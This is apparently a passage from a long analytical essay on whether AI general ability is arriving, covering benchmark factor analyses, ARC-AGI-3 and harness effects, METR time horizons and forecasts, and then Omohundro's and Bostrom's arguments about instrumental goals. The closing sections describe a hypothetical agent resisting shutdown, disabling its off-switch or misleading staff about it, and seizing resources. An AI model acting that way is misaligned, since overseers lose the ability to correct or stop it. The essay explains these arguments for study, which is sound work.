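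Model size predicts the general factor to some extent. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between their factor and the number of parameters, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three factors (comprehension, reasoning and language modelling) instead of one. The largest of these correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since factor analysis can't detect an ability that no test measures.

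Newer models are usually larger and better trained, so scores on almost any two tests will be strongly correlated in a sample that runs from 2019 to 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tried to remove this effect by fitting a trend over time to each of five tests and analysing how far each of 19 models was above or below the trend. The common factor then explained 77% of the variation, down from 90%. Release date therefore isn't the whole explanation, but some of the remaining correlation could come from differences in size, training text and budget, which exist even between models released on the same day.

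Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether competence spreads between tasks in people. Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 that a single general ability explained why scores on different tests correlate. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small abilities and different tests shared some of them.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers improve each one separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch's analysis found a small second component in the scores, on which Anthropic's models scored high. These models did well at tasks that require a series of actions with software, and less well at vision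 and advanced mathematics. This is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at mathematics.

Krakauer thinks that models are becoming more specialised, but some of his evidence is weak. The common factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024, but the later group had only four models. He also reports that once he removed the common factor, the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. The average would be about −1/4 whatever the models were like, because when five tests count about equally towards the factor, each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero.

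In *From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise*, Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues (2025) report no significant link between narrow and broad abilities, which seems to contradict the whole pattern. They gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 2, 1,000 American bar exam questions from seven areas of law and 240 problems of the kind psychologists use to detect errors in people's reasoning. In one, the model must judge whether Jack is more likely to be a professor or a professor who plays the piano. The correlations between legal and reasoning scores within each model ranged from −0.11 to 0.29, and none was statistically significant.

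This method can't support the paper's conclusion. The published significance values imply that each correlation came from about seven pairs of numbers, presumably one for each area of law. With seven pairs, even a correlation of 0.7 would not be statistically significant. It is also unclear which reasoning score would correspond to a score in contract law. More importantly, each correlation was calculated within one model, but the question is whether models that are better at law are also better at reasoning. The averages in the same paper suggest that they are. ChatGPT-4 and Claude had the two highest scores on both kinds of problem, Mistral had the lowest on both, and the six pairs of averages correlate at about 0.83. Six models are too few to prove much, and model size could explain this correlation too.

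### Training in one subject and testing in others

To find out whether one skill improves another, researchers have to train a model on the first and test it on the second. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics. They took copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a medium-sized model that had learned to continue text but not to answer requests, and trained them on the same mathematics problems in different ways.

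One way was supervised fine-tuning, in which the copy learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. The other was reinforcement learning, in which the copy wrote its own solutions and training strengthened whatever had led to correct answers. Huan and colleagues then gave the copies four mathematics tests, four tests of other reasoning (science, coding, planning and medical exams) and four tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The table gives average scores in per cent. The fine-tuning scores are for the copy that learned from solutions with the reasoning written out.

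| Tests | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that average come to 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the average score in all three groups of tests. Fine-tuning raised the mathematics scores nearly as much but seriously harmed performance on other tests. For example, the fine-tuned copy's score for following instructions fell from 69.2% to 42.3%. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the original model's choice of words much less than fine-tuning did. That makes sense, since training a copy on its own solutions should change how it writes less than training it to imitate another model.

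A single planning test accounts for most of the improvement in other reasoning. The original model scored 10.7% on it, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 65.4%. Without that test, the original model averages 36.6%, the reinforcement-learning copy 46.2% and the fine-tuned copy 37.5%. The original model had solved 60% of one of the mathematics tests, so it may have done badly at planning partly because it didn't present its answers in the required form. If so, some of the apparent transfer came from learning to finish an answer properly.

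That explanation is less convincing for the gains in science questions (from 42.6% to 57.7%) and coding (from 29.7% to 40.6%). Scores on the medical exam barely moved, perhaps because it depends more on remembered facts. Training in mathematics apparently can improve reasoning in other subjects, but it won't teach a model medical facts, such as which antibiotic to use.

The researchers also examined more than 20 published models that other developers had trained to reason, and most of those that did well at mathematics had not carried the gains into other areas. Reinforcement learning again went with better transfer. The published models differed in many other ways, though, and the controlled experiment used only one starting model and one subject. It supports premise 2 to the extent that a skill can spread, but it also shows that the same lessons can make a model worse at other things. (Harmful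 behaviour can spread from narrow training too, which matters for premise 4.)

### Learning unfamiliar games

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a hidden rule has changed them, and must apply the rule to a new grid. By July 2026 the best models scored above 90% on both.

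The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. This benchmark uses small turn-based games instead and gives no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no preparation solved all 135 games.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes:

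(human actions / AI actions)², with a maximum of 1.

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model gets 25% for the level. If the model needed 100, it gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean the model solved a level slowly, and a score of 60% doesn't mean it solved 60% of the games.

The best score at release was 0.50%, after ARC Prize revised its first figures. Later models improved on it very quickly.

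| Model | Tested in 2026 | Score on the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand to keep track of them. This is much closer to the evidence required for premise 2 than a convincing chorale is, because a program that only joins up fragments of earlier games would have had little chance of doing it.

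However, developers may have prepared their models for this kind of game, since they could study the format after March and train on similar puzzles without seeing the secret ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility about Opus 5 and compares its result with one from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of a particular genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

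Astra also has a second ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9%, which differs from the first because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. With Astra, it preserved the model's internal reasoning state between moves and condensed the earlier parts of long sessions.

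The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, because Astra could reuse earlier work. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result on the standard harness. TNW concludes that the scaffolding mattered more than the reasoning setting. But the scaffolding helped manage memory and didn't explain the games, so the model still had to work out their rules itself.

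Other harnesses contain such guidance. In tests with Duke University that The Decoder describes, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness written by people for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. Chollet would exclude a harness like that, but in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use if developers report them clearly. By that standard, 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do with its usual software, and 62.7% is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

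ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is general AI. When an earlier OpenAI model did well on the first ARC test in 2024, Chollet wrote that passing it was not the same as achieving general AI. He said general AI would be here when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. Even a perfect score on one set of games can't show that people can no longer invent such tasks. ARC Prize also holds that a general AI shouldn't need outside help with new tasks, and Astra scored well short of full marks without OpenAI's adapter.

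The only later results come from one news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). In December, GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly reached 100% with the provider adapter. The team Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using a system that can run offline. If a system prepared for these games can score that well, a high score needn't come from a general-purpose system. This is what Chollet meant when he said developers can buy skill.

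Some researchers doubt that such tests are worth much. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared ARC scores with a ranking based on people's votes for the better of two answers, and found that the two ordered the models differently. They propose measuring generality directly, as a model's average success over a specified range of tasks, weighted by how often each task comes up. If 60% of an office's requests are for letters, which a model writes acceptably 90% of the time, and 40% are for schedules, which it gets right half the time, its score is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

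That number is more useful to the office than a score on puzzle games, but less useful for judging premise 2. A model that had memorised how to do every task in the range would score as well as one that could learn new tasks.

### Strong models that fail at easy tasks

In July 2026, the same AI model could do research mathematics but failed at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) credits GPT-5.6 Sol with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, and with beating the video game *Pokémon FireRed*. The model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of simple games. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls this scandalously bad because people reliably score above 90%, and scandalously good because the company's previous model had managed only 0.43%.

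The harness caused much of Sol's failure by discarding the model's reasoning after every action. In one game, no leading model got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history. With those settings, its overall score was 38.3%. (OpenAI calls this a tripling, so its own starting figure was probably higher than 7.8%.) Even then, Sol did much worse than untrained people.

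The gap also appears across many tests. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) is an attempt to place people and models on the same four scales. A single scale didn't work because most people score nearly perfectly on abstract puzzles but do little better than guessing on graduate science questions, while many models do the reverse.

The best models outperformed every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one set of hard science questions, the best model scored 94.6%, experts 81.2% and skilled people from other fields 22%. On abstract puzzles, the best models probably outperformed the average person but not the experts. The evidence for this is thin, because only 6% of the possible scores were available, and in four of ten runs the best models scored below the average person. The analysis dates from the end of August, just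 before Astra.

Sol's results are a strong reason not to apply Kasparov's assumption to machines, even when the feat is much more impressive than composing a chorale. They are weaker evidence against premise 2, because within two months Astra had scored 62.7% on the harness where Sol scored 7.8%. But Sol had scored above 90% on the first two ARC tests and still did badly when ARC Prize replaced the grids with games. If Astra did well on another new format without any chance to prepare, that would be better evidence of general ability than another high score on the present games.

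## Capability trends as evidence

A capability trend is a series of measurements over time of what the best AI systems can do. It shows how quickly they are improving as well as how capable they are. A single ARC-AGI-3 score, for example, could not show how quickly models were improving at unfamiliar games.

A trend also lets people make forecasts that can be proved wrong, because extending it means naming a date and a level of performance. If someone hears a program's chorale and predicts only that general AI will arrive eventually, centuries could pass without proving them wrong. After a few years, forecasts based on trends have a record, and a method that has predicted well deserves more trust than one that hasn't.

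Anyone who uses a trend as evidence for premise 2 assumes that the measure tracks general ability and that whatever caused the growth will continue. The ratings of chess programs rose for decades, and someone who extended the trend could have predicted roughly when a computer would beat Kasparov, but that prediction would have been only about chess, not about general ability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

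The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which a computer can mark. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (If one person needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the geometric mean is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes.) Each model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

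success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first estimates of the model's time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These imply a k of about 0.58. On the same curve, the model would reach 95% success only on tasks that take a person about two minutes. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so the two-minute figure is only an illustration.

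The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as the time a model can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed at another third. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who works on the same code every day would often be faster.

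### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded time horizons for the models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | Released December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours |
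| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, doubling about every 4.7 months. Published doubling times vary a good deal, mostly because they use different start dates. The 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and added that growth might have sped up since 2024. In Time Horizon 1.1, a revision with more long tasks, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and found a doubling time of 196 days over the full series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

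If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold in a year; if it doubles every 89 days, it grows about 17-fold. An estimate that starts in 2024 captures a recent speed-up better, but it uses fewer models, so one unusual model can change the result.

The measurements also became less reliable as the models improved. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it was running out of them. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that the results were becoming more sensitive to modelling choices. When it added Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

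*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on 20 November with tasks that take people much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, so they are only a rough guide.

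They do allow a test of the earlier trend. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and Astra came out about 17 months later. By then, a doubling every seven months would have taken the horizon to about 10 hours, and a doubling every four months to about 35 hours. The faster rate, which METR had mentioned in 2025 only as a possibility, came much closer to the 40 hours of a working week, though METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

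### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only while some models fail it, so no one test can cover the whole period from GPT-4 to Astra. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared, provided that other models link the tests they did take.

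GPT-4 scores about 126 on this index, o1 about 142, GPT-5 150 and Astra 167. The units are arbitrary, so these scores don't mean that Astra is a third better than GPT-4, but people can compare how fast scores rise. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives Epoch's estimate as 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

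In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam writes that each doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success has corresponded to a rise of about five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent figures. This agreement supports the arithmetic, but the two measures may share a bias. Epoch AI found that capabilities had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both subjects, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch warned that progress might not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

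### Whether the measures track general ability

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects to every chart of this kind because nobody has a scale on which one more point always means the same gain in AI capability, the way one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. Measuring in hours, as METR does, doesn't solve the problem, because a model that goes from one-hour to two-hour tasks may have gained more or less ability than one that goes from 100-hour to 200-hour tasks. METR's chart can support the claim that task length is growing exponentially, but not that intelligence is.

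In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes the tasks because none involves cooperating or competing with anyone and very few penalize mistakes. METR itself had listed these differences from ordinary work. Witkin adds that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

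METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to self-driving, everyday computer use and other areas, though often with weaker data. METR found similar exponential growth in these areas, so the growth isn't limited to programming. But the horizons themselves were very different, and a model with a 16-hour horizon in software may not have one in law.

Work that calls for judgement is a harder case. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks in the November update. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

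The best evidence about real work comes from the AI companies. In its November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company estimates how often its agents finish research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures put the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work at two or three hours, a small fraction of the working week that Astra reportedly manages on METR's tasks. But the agents did better at the longer tasks in October than they had at the shorter ones in March. The length of task they could complete about one time in four must therefore have more than doubled in seven months. OpenAI cautions that its staff may also have changed which tasks they hand over.

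Naam is less impressed. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's chart would predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. An expert may need only a tenth of the time a newcomer does, which could explain a tenfold gap but not one this large. He also argues that the gap widened between June and October.

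METR's chart therefore probably exaggerates what models can do in an ordinary job, and perhaps how fast they are improving at it. It is still better evidence for premise 2 than a convincing chorale composed by AI, because the same models are improving at many kinds of task at once.

### Whether the causes of growth will persist

A trend can continue after its original cause has run out if another takes over, as seems to have happened at OpenAI. The company has published figures for how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of writing. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that these figures barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Almost all the progress in that period came from later training and from having models reason at length before answering. Pretraining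 began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing. A company can quite easily scale up reinforcement learning tenfold when it uses 1% of the company's computing, but not when it already uses half. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, though the prediction covers another year.

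A newer possible cause is AI itself. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. METR also warned that its index might overstate real improvement, because it measures easily checked tasks, and that growth in the comparison period might have been unusually low.

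Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, improving methods three times as fast without extra computing power takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so she guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. If that effect compounded, a naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

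Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study, herself calls the extrapolation naive. Her chain of estimates starts from a factor of two that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Naam cites a different explanation of the factor from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not account for much of it. METR also saw no major obstacle to another 12 months of progress, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

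### How long until a month of work

Suppose a model can do 16-hour tasks half the time, as METR estimated for Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(167 / 16) ≈ 3.4.

The horizon would reach a working month in about 14 months if it doubles every four months, or in about 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, that would be between about May 2027 and March 2028.

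The projection can also start later, from Astra's 40 hours, which leaves only about 2.1 doublings. These would take about seven months at the reported rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 14 months at the old rate of one every seven months, which gives a range from April to November 2027. The two ranges overlap, but both depend on measurements that METR or its reporters have hedged heavily.

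Even if the forecast comes true, the model will fail half of its month-long tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls 50% a low bar, and for most employers it is. If the new model's success rate fell with task length as Opus 4.5's did, it would reach 80% only on tasks of about 16 hours. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Those two horizons are closer together than Opus 4.5's, and the same ratio would give the new model an 80% horizon of about 42 hours. Getting the same task right every time is harder still. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* describes a test in which each model tried each task three times, on jobs involving email, calendars and receipts. Astra had the best score but got all three attempts right on fewer than half of the tasks.

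The forecast also leaves out kinds of work that METR's tasks don't cover. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model scored 12% on a set of long assignments in eleven fields, and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. In the finance task, the model had to find what it needed among about 2,000 files. Nobody can calculate the chance of harm from the horizon either, because a month-long task can be harmless, such as building a payroll system, or harmful, such as stealing from one.

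### Forecasts of general AI

To predict when general AI will arrive, a forecaster also has to decide what counts as general AI, and the forecasts below use quite different tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's forecast comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gave his forecast in a remark quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

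| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up the development of better AI | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a text-based Turing test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an Atari game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, does well on exams and coding problems, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
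| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts) or 2047 (forecasters with strong records) |

A system could replace every accountant and still not count as Metaculus's first general AI because it couldn't assemble the car, while one that passed all the Metaculus tests could fail the institute's because it was a mediocre barrister. The institute's dates are also medians that assume general AI arrives before 2100. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that it had arrived. Somebody could therefore accept all four dates without contradiction. The forecasters do disagree about how fast AI is progressing, but by less than the dates suggest.

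People who expect fast progress have a mixed record. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which, by Naam's reading, AI would by late 2026 be doing software tasks that take people months. Astra's time horizon of a working week falls well short of that. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that time horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

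Other forecasts underestimated how fast AI would progress. Researchers who studied how well models do without writing out their reasoning used data up to April 2026 to predict that the 50% horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes for Astra, which came out in September 2026. Greenblatt, who had earlier overestimated progress, also went on to underestimate it. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic.

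Sceptics have made mistakes too. A 2017 article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argued that AI progress had not been exponential in any meaningful sense but had come in irregular and often unexpected spurts. The recent advances, it said, were all in narrow tasks such as recognising images, and nearly all of them depended on large collections of examples labelled by people. Learning without labels remained a major open problem.

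This was a mostly fair description of 2017 but a poor guide to the next decade, because language models soon learned a wide range of tasks from ordinary, unlabelled text. The remark about spurts has held up better. Progress has been steady enough for a line through METR's time horizons to predict later models tolerably well, but scores on single tests can still jump within months, as they did on ARC-AGI-3. The article also called the probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future exceedingly small. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, so that claim remains open, though few people who follow these trends would now call the probability exceedingly small.

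More recent sceptics' claims have held up better where they were narrower. Marcus complained in May 2026 that the horizon doesn't measure reliability, and this still applies to Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose experts gave the latest dates in the table, has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

All this evidence concerns premise 2, whether and when general ability will arrive. It has some bearing on premise 3, since a system that can carry a software project through a month of setbacks could presumably do the same with a harmful plan. But METR gives its models a goal and measures whether they reach it, so a longer horizon doesn't show which goals a system will pursue when its instructions leave room for choice. The pace of growth affects premise 4 less directly, through the time available for work on safeguards.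 If the ability to do month-long tasks arrives in 14 months rather than 24, engineers will have ten fewer months to test those safeguards.

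## From general reasoning ability to harm

Premise 3 of the everyday argument is that a system with general deductive power and a goal could work out harmful ways to achieve that goal. This is hard to deny when the goal itself is harmful. People disagree about it much more when the goal sounds harmless and whoever set it means no harm.

Having a goal here means only that a system chooses actions by how likely they are to bring about some result. A chess program has a goal in this sense, though it presumably has no feelings.

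### Harmless goals and harmful means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems with harmless goals could still do harm unless people designed them carefully. His usual example is a chess robot, which he describes at more length in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013). The robot chooses whatever it expects will win it the most games against good players. If somebody unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that, and nothing in its goal gives it a reason to avoid hurting the person. Extra computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, and it could get the money by robbing a bank. If somebody tried to make it play draughts as well, it would have a reason to resist, because it would then play less chess.

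Staying plugged in and getting money are instrumental goals, meaning that an agent pursues them because they help it reach another goal. (An agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal.) Omohundro calls them drives, meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that "drive" wrongly suggests a psychological urge. Few people feel a drive to file a tax return, but people file one to avoid trouble that would get in the way of almost anything else they want.

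Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis generalizes Omohundro's argument. He claims that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals (those an agent pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these instrumental goals. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's present final goals, becoming better at reasoning, improving technology and acquiring resources.

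Bostrom qualifies his claims about nearly all of these instrumental goals. A program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy. An agent might change its own final goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock. An agent that faces strong competitors, or lacks the technology to use extra resources efficiently, may not find them worth the effort. The thesis is therefore about what usually helps agents achieve their goals, and it can't show what a particular system will do.

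Bostrom argues that giving a system a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. Once the agent had made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. But he says this would happen only if the agent lost nothing it valued by checking again. Suppose another check would raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the agent values success at 1. The check is then worth 0.0009 to it, so losing something it valued at 0.001 would be enough to stop it. It may therefore not take much to make a modest goal safer.

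### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis is a reason not to rely on the common assumption that a sufficiently intelligent machine would realise that chess is less important than human life.

He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, which is close to what general deductive power means here. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except when it will happen on a future Tuesday. The man will choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and would use that skill to move all his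 dental appointments to Tuesdays.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that it doesn't imply that giving a system any particular goal would be easy in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending this modest thesis and then relying on a stronger one about how likely hostile AI is. The criticism is fair when writers do this. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, which includes the claim that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that anyone will build a dangerous one.

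### The shutdown example

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced his argument to the claim that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play when it is off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, and that members of his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent values finishing its task at 1 and not finishing it at 0. If people can switch it off, they might do so too early, and its chance of finishing is 0.8. If it disables the switch, its chance is 0.95. An agent that cares only about finishing will therefore disable the switch.

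If the agent's designers include in its goal a penalty of 0.3 for disabling the switch, disabling it is worth 0.95 − 0.3 = 0.65. This is less than 0.8, so the agent leaves the switch alone. Any penalty above 0.15 would have the same effect. The penalty changes the agent's goal but not its intelligence or its chances of success.

The result also depends on how much the task matters to the agent and how likely it is to get away with disabling the switch:

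| Situation | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of trying to disable it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.80 | 0.95 | Disables it |
| Penalty of 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | Leaves it alone |
| Penalty of 0.3, but finishing is worth 3 | 2.40 | 2.55 | Disables it |
| No penalty, but an attempt works only 60% of the time | 0.80 | 0.57 | Leaves it alone |

A penalty large enough for one task can be too small for a more important one. The designers also have to define what they are penalising. An agent that persuades the night staff that the switch is faulty hasn't disabled it, but has still prevented them from using it.

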